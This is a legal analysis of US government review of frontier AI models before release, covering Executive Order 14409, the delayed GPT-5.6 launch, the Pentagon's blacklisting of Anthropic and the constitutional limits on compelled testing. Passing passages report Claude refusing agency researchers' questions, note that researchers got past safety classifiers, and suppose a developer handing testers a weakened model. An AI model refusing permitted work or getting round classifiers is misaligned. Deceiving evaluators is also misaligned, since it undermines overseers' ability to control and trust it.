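Executive Order 14409 created a second route, run mainly by security agencies. Section 3 of the Federal Register text gave them 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design the voluntary framework that gives the government 30 days of access to a model before other trusted partners get it. Developers can also use the framework to ask whether a model still in development is covered, and to work with the government to choose those partners. The section contains a clause against mandatory licensing and preclearance, and it gives officials no role in deciding when the public gets a model.

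The Congressional Research Service points out that the order does not define a covered frontier model. Because the benchmark is classified, a developer may have to ask the government to find out whether its model is covered. Even a developer that would rather stay out of the program therefore has a reason to contact the government before a launch.

The agencies finished the framework by the deadline of 1 August, but the White House did not publish it. An official confirmed its completion but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had still not seen the details on 4 August, the day of the White House briefing, according to people who spoke to Semafor for *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Companies that the White House did not brief had to consider joining a program whose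 terms they could not read. Without the text, outsiders also cannot check whether the framework is as voluntary as the order requires, or what happens to a developer that withdraws during a review.

On 29 September, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House accord on safety. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists what they promised: internal controls that monitor models in training and in use, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest. None of these promises commits the companies to giving the government a model to test. The accord says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law. The White House announced no way of enforcing the accord, which President Trump called "morally binding" (Duball,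 *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

On 3 December, officials and the companies set dates for some of these promises. According to the White House statement quoted by CNA (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for their internal controls by 31 December. They committed to have minimum standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. The wording is softer for the board committee, which the companies "will aim to" have meet by 31 January.

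The testing agreements and the accord cover different sets of companies. Microsoft has a testing agreement but did not sign the accord. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but are not among the five developers whose testing agreements CAISI has announced.

### The launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Instead it began with a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. The company said it had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities, and was limiting the launch "at their request". Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI was working with the government to reach general availability as fast as it could. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

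The government's request to OpenAI went further than Executive Order 14409. The framework did not exist yet, and section 3 covers the period before a developer's trusted partners get a model. OpenAI's partners already had GPT-5.6. The government asked for a delay between partner access and public release, which the order does not mention. In practice, the request held up public release for at least 12 days.

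The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that collected these statements, argues that the administration now runs a de facto licensing system. In its view, the government decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. No single step amounts to licensing, but the letter to Anthropic showed every other developer what could happen to a company that displeased the administration. The think tank also worries that, without public rules, an administration could play favorites. In its hypothetical examples, an administration names one political party's national committee a trusted partner and leaves out the other's, or holds back a model while letting a competitor launch. The article accepts that restricting Anthropic's Mythos model may have been legitimate, but objects that the President can do such things alone and in secret.

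Review looks voluntary because the companies agreed to it and nobody has set a penalty for refusing. WilmerHale's reading of the order supports this view, but the firm published it on the day Trump signed the order, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, so it doesn't take the letter into account. The better argument that review is voluntary is that developers have their own reasons to cooperate. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to government testing almost two years before anyone used export controls against a model. Government testers may also find a dangerous flaw that the developer missed, and they can draw on classified knowledge of how foreign hackers work.

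Those reasons explain why a company would accept testing, but they don't explain very well why OpenAI would keep paying customers waiting after it had decided to launch. Altman's remarks suggest that he did not feel free to go ahead, and a company that needs a "green light" is treating the government as a licensing authority, whether or not it is one. Still, one delay of about two weeks is weak evidence of a licensing system. The claim of de facto licensing would be properly tested if a developer turned down such a request and launched anyway. If the developer faced no consequences, the claim would look much weaker.

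### When a request becomes a threat

Officials may ask companies for things, even insistently, but the First Amendment bars them from using threats to make private parties suppress speech that the government could not suppress directly.

The Supreme Court set out this rule in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had created a commission to protect young people from indecent books. The commission could not ban books or fine anyone. It sent book distributors notices that listed titles it considered objectionable for people under 18. It thanked the distributors in advance for their "cooperation", reminded them of its duty to recommend obscenity prosecutions, and told them that the local police had copies of the lists. After each notice, a police officer usually visited Max Silverstein & Sons, a wholesale distributor, to ask what it had done about the listed books. Silverstein stopped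 selling them and returned unsold copies.

Four publishers sued, and the commission argued that it had only given advice, which Silverstein was free to ignore. The Court disagreed, 8–1, writing that people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats" of prosecution. It judged the scheme by its effect, which was to take books out of circulation without a trial.

*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) applied the rule to Maria Vullo, who ran the New York department that supervises insurers and banks. According to the NRA's complaint, she met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's after the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, and pointed out several violations of insurance law. She allegedly said she would be less interested in pursuing these if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups, and Lloyd's agreed. The Supreme Court held unanimously that these facts,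 if true, would violate the First Amendment. Vullo could criticize the NRA harshly and enforce insurance law, but she could not threaten enforcement to punish the group's advocacy.

Courts look at the whole context to tell persuasion from coercion. The *Vullo* opinion discusses four considerations that lower courts had used, none of which is decisive alone: the official's wording and tone, whether the official has regulatory power, whether the recipient took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences.

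In the case of GPT-5.6, regulatory power was the factor that mattered most for OpenAI. The government had just stopped a direct competitor from serving its newest models, on legal grounds that would apply about as well to OpenAI's models. Fable 5 was still offline on the day of the limited launch. Altman's phrase "bad news" also suggests that OpenAI felt pressure, although he did not say anyone had threatened the company.

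The other two considerations favor the government. OpenAI described a request and did not report any warning about the consequences of refusing. It did not say which office made the request. This matters because a request from BIS would carry an implied threat that one from a White House science adviser would not. Officials could also argue that the letter to Anthropic responded to a particular jailbreak and had nothing to do with OpenAI.

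The officials could also argue that their purpose was different. In both earlier cases, officials disliked the content of the books or the gun group's message. Here they would say they were worried about hacking, not about any opinions in the model's output. Neither case helps a developer unless releasing a model counts as protected speech, which is disputed.

OpenAI would probably lose such a case because the public facts don't include a threat. A single email telling it to remember what had happened to Anthropic could change that, because a judge could then consider the warning together with the letter and the government's power. Kessler came close to giving such a warning in July, when he spoke to Congress about BIS's tools for limiting a model's spread. A developer that received a "request" from BIS after that hearing would have a considerably better claim than OpenAI had in June.

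### What the government can demand as a customer

The government can also pressure developers by choosing whom to buy from. The Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, or Procurement Act, lets the President set policies he considers necessary for an "economical and efficient" system of federal purchasing. Presidents have used those words to impose a variety of conditions on contractors. In *Kahn*, a case about wage and price standards, the D.C. Circuit court of appeals required a close enough link between the condition and economical, efficient purchasing, and found one because lower inflation would cut the government's costs.

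The same court found a limit in *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996). President Clinton had ordered agencies not to make contracts above $100,000 with companies that permanently replaced striking workers. He argued that long strikes with replacement workers made contractors less reliable. But the National Labor Relations Act allows companies to hire permanent replacements, and the court held that Clinton could not use contracts to take that right away. It rejected his claim to be acting as an ordinary customer because his order set labor policy for a large part of the economy.

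*Reich* would not block a contract clause requiring testing today, since no statute gives developers a right to release models without testing. That could change if Congress passed a law making review voluntary, because a developer could then argue that the clause took away a choice Congress had protected.

More recent cases concern how far the Procurement Act extends. In September 2021 President Biden ordered federal contractors to have their employees vaccinated against Covid-19, because fewer sick workers would mean fewer delays. The Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits all ruled against the mandate at a preliminary stage. They saw the act as a law about how the government buys goods and services, and thought it did not let the President regulate the health of everyone who works for a contractor. The Ninth Circuit upheld the mandate in 2023 but later vacated its decision because Biden had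 revoked the order.

Appeals courts also disagreed about Biden's April 2021 order requiring contractors to pay at least $15 an hour. In 2024, the Tenth Circuit sided with the government and the Ninth Circuit ruled against it. The Fifth Circuit, which had ruled against the vaccine mandate, sided with the government in February 2025, treating pay as a more ordinary subject for a contract than employees' medical decisions. The Supreme Court had not settled the disagreement when Trump revoked the order in March 2025, so the limits of the act still depend on where a contractor sues.

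Under these cases, a clause requiring 30 days' access before release would be easy to defend if it covered only the models that an agency buys. Any careful customer tests software before relying on it, and an agency could negotiate the clause into its own contract without a presidential order. Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI" took a similar approach to content, telling agencies to include terms on ideological neutrality in their contracts for language models.

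A clause that covered every frontier model the contractor develops, including ones it never sells to the government, would be legally more doubtful. The government could argue that a model capable of breaking into federal networks costs it money no matter who buys the model, and that early access lets agencies repair their systems more cheaply. That connection is about as close as the one between inflation and government spending in *Kahn*. But the courts that rejected the vaccine mandate would probably say that the President was using contracts to regulate a company's other business. A clause forbidding the contractor to release a model to anyone until officials approved would be even harder to defend, because it would govern sales in which the government is neither buyer nor seller.

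Even the narrow clause could cover most of the leading developers. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says that in May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to use their products on its classified networks. A clause requiring contractors to use only models that the government had tested could also cover developers that sell through others. A developer that broke the clause could lose the contract and, in a serious case, its eligibility for future ones. A developer with no federal business could ignore the clause.

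### The blacklisting of Anthropic

The government can also exclude a company from its supply chain, as it did after Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms for using Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on 27 February and 3 March 2026 Trump and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, ordered every federal agency to stop using its products permanently, and banned defense contractors from doing any business with it, even outside military work. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars.

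The Pentagon relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts. The California judge ruled for the company on 27 August. She held that the government had misused one of the statutes, 10 U.S.C. 3252, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national-security system. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that she also found the supply-chain-risk designation under that statute was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements about AI policy. She called the government's record "slim" and permanently blocked that designation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product.

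A month later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one against Anthropic under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), and upheld the designation. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that this act refers to the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, might sabotage or manipulate a product. The majority therefore did not require hostile intent. It accepted that the Pentagon had skipped a required procedure before excluding the company, but called the error harmless. It also thought that the designation followed from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not from its advocacy.

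The D.C. Circuit majority read the facts generously for the government. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would violate its terms of use. The majority considered it reasonable to fear that the model might refuse to cooperate mid-operation. The dissenting judge read FASCSA as requiring malicious intent.

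On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that presumptively reaches every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The designation remains in force, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) advises defense contractors to keep treating it as an active requirement.

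The Pentagon could try to use the September ruling against a developer that refused pre-release review. If a model that might decline an order is a supply-chain risk, officials could say the same of a model whose developer will not let them test it. A court following the D.C. Circuit might well agree when the Pentagon wants to use the software. But the designation would only remove the developer from military supply chains, so the developer could still release the model to everyone else. A developer that had publicly criticized the review program could also argue retaliation, a claim that succeeded in California and failed in Washington over the same events.

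### Which promises can anyone enforce?

| Commitment | Means of enforcement |
|---|---|
| Early access for CAISI or the NSA | None in the order; contract law only if a signed agreement creates a binding duty |
| Truthful answers to government testers | Prosecution for false statements |
| An external auditor by 31 December 2026 | None directly; a deception case if a company falsely claims to have one |
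| Minimum control standards by 31 January 2027 | The same |
| A board committee meeting by 31 January 2027 | Almost none, because the companies only "aim" to hold it |
| An access clause in a federal contract | Loss of the contract, and possibly a suit for breach |

A promise usually becomes a contract only if each side gives something in return and both intend to be bound. The accord does not easily fit that definition, because it is a one-page statement of what companies plan to do and the President claimed only moral force for it. The testing agreements are more formal, but NIST described the 2024 versions as memoranda of understanding, a form that parties often choose to avoid creating contractual duties.

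The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies over deceptive practices, including claims likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A company can therefore be liable for lying about a promise it was free not to make. The FTC applied this principle for years to Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, voluntary programs for moving Europeans' personal data to the United States. It brought dozens of cases against companies that falsely claimed to be members.

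An AI developer that advertised independent audits in 2027 without having hired an auditor would run the same risk. A developer that tried to hire one and missed the deadline probably would not, because failing to carry out a plan is different from lying about it. The FTC usually gets an order against a first offender rather than a fine, though violating the order can be expensive. The agency would also have to choose to bring the case. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of four officials leading the President's new Super Intelligence Force, which Crowell & Moring says will consult AI companies for its report on the technology.

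The companies also take on a legal risk by carrying out their commitments jointly. They agreed in the accord to meet regularly and set standards, and private plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over their alleged coordination to slow AI development. A voluntary accord gives them much less of a defense than an act of Congress would.

Lying to the government's testers is the breach that carries the most legal risk. Knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison, even if the company had no duty to speak to the agency. If a developer gave CAISI a weakened model and said it was the version it planned to release, or falsified the results of its own tests, the people responsible could face prosecution.

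## Would compelled access or a ban on release be constitutional?

Congress could give the President many of the powers he now lacks over frontier models, but not a power that the Constitution denies to the whole federal government. The First Amendment protects speech, the Fourth restricts searches, and the Fifth protects property and guarantees fair procedure. These limits also bind Congress, so a developer could raise the same objections to a review statute as to an executive order. Those objections would probably not defeat a carefully written law that required a month of confidential testing. A ban on release with no end date would be much harder to defend.

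### The rules for licensing speech

A prior restraint is an official act that stops speech before it happens, unlike a fine or a lawsuit afterwards. Courts presume prior restraints are unconstitutional, partly because the public cannot judge speech that never appeared. Lawyers dispute whether releasing an AI model counts as speech. If it does, a rule requiring developers to get permission before release would be a prior restraint.

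The leading case on licensing is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required theaters to submit films to a board of censors before showing them. Ronald Freedman showed *Revenge at Daybreak* in Baltimore without submitting it. The state admitted that the board would have approved the film, but it convicted him anyway.

The justices reversed the conviction. Justice Brennan accepted that a state may require advance submission, but he objected to Maryland's procedure. The board had no deadline. If it refused a film, the exhibitor had to sue, persuade a judge, and keep the film off the screen in the meantime. One exhibitor had needed six months to win. Brennan held that a licensing scheme for films must include these safeguards:

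- The censor must approve the film within a short, fixed period or go to court to stop it.
- The censor must prove that the Constitution does not protect the film.
- Any restraint before the court rules must only preserve the status quo, for the shortest period that allows a sound decision.
- The court must reach a final decision promptly.

Judges disagree about how much of this applies outside film censorship. In a 1990 case on licenses for adult businesses, Justice O'Connor thought the government need not go to court when the applicant has good reason to sue. A frontier developer with billions of dollars at stake would have such a reason.

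Brennan also suggested that exhibitors could submit a film early enough to settle any dispute before opening night. A developer could do the same before launching a model. Anthropic has proposed a procedure close to the one in *Freedman*. In an October 2026 letter quoted in CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*, it wrote that when a review finds a serious risk, "the government should be able to ask a court to block it".

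### Two rulings on source code

The closest software precedents come from the encryption controls of the 1990s, when programmers often needed an export license to post source code online. Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. The State Department told him he needed a license to export the code and even his English instructions for writing such a program.

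In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), two of three judges held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. Judge Betty Fletcher reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. She rejected the argument that code loses protection because it can also control a computer. The rules failed the *Freedman* test because the 90-day limit no longer applied once an application went to the President, and because applicants could not challenge a denial in court. Judge Nelson dissented because most people who obtain encryption code want to encrypt messages and have no interest in the ideas it expresses.

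Fletcher stressed that her holding was narrow and that much software is surely not expressive. Her opinion stood for less than five months. On 30 September 1999, the Ninth Circuit withdrew it in a short order, *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice*, so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its encryption rules the following January, and the larger group never ruled. Other judges may find Fletcher's reasoning persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

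Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department let him export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code but said that an electronic version might need a license. In *Peter D. Junger v. William Daley, United States Secretary of Commerce* (2000), a three-judge Sixth Circuit panel unanimously held that the First Amendment protects source code. The judges said that courts should consider what the code does when deciding whether the government's reasons for regulating it are strong enough. They wrote that national security could outweigh free speech, but that the government would have to show that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural". They did not decide whether the encryption rules met that standard, and sent the case back because the rules had changed.

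### Are weights speech?

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model, because engineers write, read and discuss them. They think it does not protect the weights, because nobody discusses them number by number and they serve as instructions to a machine. They compare weights to object code, the version of a program that a computer executes, and incorrectly say that the Ninth Circuit denied object code protection. Judge Fletcher's opinion took no position on object code, because the program at issue, Snuffle, did not involve any.

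Bernstein won because he had evidence that cryptographers communicate through source code, and a developer would need similar evidence that people communicate through model weights. Researchers download open weights, study them and share modified versions. But they mostly want to learn what the model can do, which its developer may not fully know, rather than what the developer was trying to tell them.

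A developer could instead base a free-speech claim on the choices behind the weights. FIRE, a free-speech advocacy group, argues in *California's new chatbot law has a free speech problem* that developers make expressive choices when they select training data, fine-tune a model, write its standing instructions and filter its answers. That argument is stronger for a chatbot's tone or its handling of politics than for its ability to find flaws in router software.

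### Are a chatbot's answers speech?

Users of a hosted model never receive its weights, so the question is whether the First Amendment protects the service and its answers. The nearest Supreme Court case is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), about Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies could remove or rank posts. The majority said that a company expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts by its own standards. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. In a concurrence, Justice Barrett asked whether a human is still making an expressive choice when a company leaves such decisions to an AI system.

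Lower courts have since reached different results:

- In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of a lawsuit over a Florida teenager's suicide to proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies. WUFT (2025) reported that she was "not prepared" to treat the chatbot's output as speech "at this stage". She did let the company assert its users' right to receive that output. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argued that she had relied too heavily on Barrett's concurrence.
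- Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?* contrasts her order with a Georgia state ruling that suggested such output could be expressive.
- In August 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused to block a California law restricting the algorithmic feeds that social media companies show to minors. According to Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts*, he compared such feeds to a mirror of the user's own interests and found that they did not express the companies' views. A chatbot differs because it composes new text.

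An argument based on users' rights looks more promising for developers. *The Listener's First Amendment* discusses an appeals court's refusal to hear a free-speech claim on behalf of Blackie the Talking Cat. The ruling meant that a cat has no constitutional rights, but it did not decide whether a person who wanted to hear Blackie had a claim. The Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda, even though the foreigners who wrote it may have had no First Amendment rights. On this reasoning, a ban on a hosted model would restrict its users' speech rights even if weights are not speech and the model has no rights. Thirty days of testing before a model's planned release would barely affect those rights.

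Requiring a company to submit a report raises a separate problem because it compels the company to speak. Lawfare reported that Elon Musk's company xAI has sued to block a California law that requires developers to post general descriptions of their training data. A confidential report to CAISI would be easier to defend because the developer would not have to tell the public anything.

### Regulating what a model does

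The government would argue that it wants to control hacking and has no interest in what a model says. It could rely on the case of David O'Brien, who burned his draft card on the steps of a Boston courthouse in 1966 to protest the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction because the government was punishing him for destroying the card, not for his message. FIRE's *What can burning a draft card teach us about agentic AI?* sets out the Court's four conditions for regulating conduct that also carries a message:

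1. The government has the constitutional power to regulate the conduct.
2. The regulation furthers an important interest.
3. That interest is unrelated to suppressing expression.
4. The regulation restricts speech no more than the interest requires.

A President acting without a statute would have trouble meeting the first condition, but Congress could meet it through its power to regulate interstate and foreign commerce. Protecting power grids and banks from hackers easily satisfies the second and third, provided officials really are worried about hacking. The fourth is the hardest for a ban on an entire model to meet, because the same system may break into a server, explain a tax form and draft a speech. A developer could argue that blocking dangerous requests, as Anthropic's classifiers were meant to do, would solve the problem while interfering less with ordinary use. The government would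 reply that people can get past classifiers, as the Amazon researchers did.

*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) helps the government here. Congress had barred American companies from distributing or hosting TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that the law burdened speech, but upheld it because Congress wanted to keep China from collecting data on 170 million American users, a reason that did not depend on what anyone posted. The justices also gave considerable weight to the government's predictions about national security. But they called their ruling narrow, and they were reviewing a statute aimed at a foreign adversary's control of an app. TikTok's owner could also have avoided the ban by selling, an option that a San Francisco developer with no foreign owner would not have. And an executive letter without reasons would give a court little evidence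 to justify deference.

The government could also avoid some of the *Freedman* requirements. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), a case about permits for large events in parks, the Supreme Court held that not all of these requirements apply to permit rules that do not depend on the content of speech. Even those rules must limit officials' discretion with standards clear enough for a court to apply.

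The review process under Executive Order 14409 would probably fail that requirement if the government made it compulsory, because its benchmark is classified and its framework was still unpublished in October, as Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*. The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* warns that without defined limits, an administration could use its powers against an AI company it considers "too woke". Such use would defeat the government's claim to regulate only function. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, therefore recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system, whether or not weights count as speech.

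A developer could also quote the White House, which wrote in a social media post when Trump signed the June order that overseeing all new models "would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation" (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*). The post would not decide the constitutional question, but the government's lawyers would have to explain it.

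Even if a court treated release as fully protected speech, the government could ask for an emergency ban. Two justices wrote in the Pentagon Papers case of 1971 that the government would have to prove that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In 1979, a federal judge found the danger serious enough to temporarily stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. It would face the same difficulty with an AI model if competitors' models could do the same things.

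### Is testing a search?

The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches of business premises as well as homes. CAISI does not conduct a search when it tests a chatbot through an ordinary account, because the company has opened the chatbot to the public. Making a developer hand over an unreleased model on a private server is different, because it would expose something the company has kept secret. Running tests on the model would also reveal more than officials could learn by looking at the weights. The Supreme Court took a similar view in 1989, when it treated both collecting railroad workers' urine and analyzing it as searches. It still allowed the tests without warrants after accidents, because of the danger to public safety.

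The most useful precedent on inspecting businesses is *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to keep guest records and show them to any police officer on demand. A hotel owner who refused risked six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The Court struck down the inspection rule, 5–4, because the owner had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before facing a penalty. Justice Sotomayor explained that the city could easily provide that chance by having officers issue administrative subpoenas, which an owner could ask a judge or hearing officer to cancel. In the meantime, the police could guard the records if they suspected the owner would tamper with them.

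Congress could apply the same procedure to AI. CAISI would issue a written demand for access to a particular model, and the developer would have several days to object before a judge. The developer would have to preserve the model while the judge decided whether the demand was relevant and reasonable in scope. Few developers would object if the tests were short and confidential, so this safeguard would place little burden on the government.

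The government might try to avoid even that step by calling frontier AI a closely regulated industry. Businesses in such industries have less privacy because they know to expect inspections. Sotomayor noted that the Court had recognized only four: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. Frontier AI has no comparable history of regulation. But she also reasoned that hotels, unlike those industries, pose no inherent "clear and significant risk to the public welfare", and that argument would be awkward for developers that warn about their own models' hacking abilities. Even for a closely regulated industry, though, the law must tell businesses what inspections to expect and limit the inspectors' discretion, and an unpublished framework does neither.

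### When does the government owe compensation?

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property for this purpose. Monsanto had spent more than $23 million on health, safety and environmental data that it gave the Environmental Protection Agency to register its pesticides. The company objected when Congress let the agency use the data to evaluate competitors' products and disclose some of it to the public.

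The Court's answer depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978, the law guaranteed the confidentiality of data that companies marked as trade secrets. Monsanto had relied on that guarantee, so breaking it could be a taking. After 1978, the company knew that the EPA might use and disclose its data and chose to submit them in return for permission to sell pesticides, so there was no taking.

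A developer that joins the voluntary program is in much the same position as Monsanto after 1978, when the company submitted data on known terms in exchange for a benefit, as long as the government keeps to the agreed terms. Officials who seized a model without offering anything in return could not argue that the developer had accepted such an exchange. A law that made testing a condition of release falls between these two cases. The government would say that permission to release is the benefit. The developer would cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which raisin growers had to set aside part of their crop for the government before selling the rest. The Court held that this was a taking and that selling raisins is not a special benefit for which growers must give up property. It distinguished *Monsanto* because pesticides are dangerous and raisins are "a healthy snack",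 and in that respect a model that can break into a bank's computer systems is more like a pesticide.

Confidential testing should also take little property from the developer, which keeps its model and its secrets. The Court said in 2021 that health and safety inspections will generally not be takings. A takings claim would be much stronger if officials leaked the weights or if the NSA kept a copy for its own hacking operations. Even then, the usual remedy is money. Monsanto could not use a takings claim to stop the EPA's program, because it could sue for compensation afterwards.

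A ban on release would probably not be a taking, even if it greatly reduced the developer's revenue. In 1979 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on selling artifacts that contained eagle feathers, although sale was their most profitable use, because the owners could still keep and display them. A developer could similarly keep using its model internally. The developer would have a stronger case if the ban were permanent and the model had cost billions to train, but would still have difficulty winning.

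### Notice and a hearing

The Fifth Amendment also bars the government from depriving anyone of property without due process, which normally means notice, reasons and a chance to respond beforehand. Mark and Scher consider due process a minor problem for AI licensing but advise lawmakers to define when a developer becomes entitled to a license. Their advice suits a future licensing system, but developers today need no general license to release a model. An official who stops a launch therefore interferes with something the developer can already lawfully do.

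In an emergency, the government can act first and hold a hearing later. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago officials seize 47 barrels of poultry they considered rotten, because people might have fallen ill during a delay and the owner could sue afterwards. The Commerce Department could defend its June letter to Anthropic in the same way, since the public was already using Fable 5. That defense weakens with each day without a hearing, and the restrictions lasted 18 days. The department would also cite a 1904 ruling that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations, which makes a ban on exports easier to defend than a ban on sales to Americans.

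The California judge who ruled for Anthropic in its blacklisting case also found a due process violation, according to Mondaq's *Anthropic Prevails On Claims In The Northern District Of California*. The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, excused the Pentagon's failure to follow procedure as harmless.

### One launch under two rules

Suppose a developer plans to launch a hosted model on 1 March, and a new statute requires it to give CAISI confidential access on 30 January. The developer can ask a judge to narrow the demand before facing any penalty. CAISI must protect the model's secrets and delete its copy after testing. The developer releases the model on 1 March unless the government has persuaded a judge to block the release.

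This law would probably survive a constitutional challenge. It meets the requirement in *Patel*, lets the developer keep its trade secrets, and sets a deadline for the government. The developer's best remaining objection would be the delay, if it could otherwise have launched on 31 January. A month is long by the standards of film censorship, but frontier models take longer to review than films.

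Now suppose no such statute exists and, on 28 February, the Commerce Secretary orders the developer not to release the model to anyone until the department is satisfied that it is safe. He sets no end date, explains no standard and offers no hearing. If releasing the model is speech, the order almost certainly fails under *Freedman*. If it is not speech, the Secretary may be able to justify a few days' delay as an emergency measure, but due process would still require a prompt hearing, where he would have to show why a model he had not tested is dangerous.

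## Who could challenge a review requirement in court?

If the Commerce Secretary blocks a developer's launch, the objections a judge can hear depend mainly on the statute the Secretary cites. Export-control law protects the Secretary best, because Congress barred companies from challenging decisions made under it through the usual kind of lawsuit against federal agencies.

### What section 4821 takes away

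Anyone "aggrieved" by an agency's action has a general right to sue under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), which sets the rules for federal rulemaking and for court review of agencies. A judge can set the action aside if it exceeds the agency's statutory authority, or if the agency skipped a required procedure or gave no reasonable explanation.

Section 4821 of ECRA, in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure*, exempts export control from the APA's rulemaking requirements and from sections 701 to 706, which contain the right to sue and the grounds for review. Its two exceptions concern civil penalties, so BIS must still give a company a formal hearing before fining it. Congress used nearly the same words in the 1979 act, in the section titled *Administrative procedure and judicial review*. According to the National Academies Press, that act was the only major export-control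 statute with such an exemption.

Lutnick did not explain in June why his restrictions on Anthropic were necessary. In an APA suit, a court might have set aside his letter for that omission alone, but section 4821 ruled out such a suit.

Section 4821 doesn't bar constitutional claims, so a developer can still sue on free-speech or due process grounds, or claim that officials were punishing it for criticizing them. But it can't turn every claim that an official exceeded a statute into a constitutional one by arguing that the official violated the separation of powers. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), a dispute over closing the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard. The Court distinguished *Youngstown* because the government there had not relied on any statute.

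If a President ordered pre-release review on his own authority, judges could fully examine whether he had the power to do so. But if he relied on a badly stretched reading of an export law, the developer would have to challenge that reading through an ultra vires claim, which is much harder to win.

### The ultra vires claim

An ultra vires claim alleges that an official acted entirely outside their legal powers. The leading modern case is *Leedom v. Kyne* (1958). Congress had forbidden the National Labor Relations Board to combine professional employees with other workers in one bargaining unit unless most of the professionals voted for it. The board combined the two groups at a Westinghouse plant without a vote. The Supreme Court let the professionals' union challenge the decision even though no statute provided for judicial review.

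The Supreme Court (2025) kept ultra vires claims narrow in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas*. The commission had licensed a company to store spent nuclear fuel in West Texas. The state and Fasken, a local ranching and oil business, argued that the commission had no power to license private storage away from a reactor. The normal review statute required challengers to have been parties to the licensing proceeding. Texas and Fasken had not been, so they fell back on an ultra vires claim.

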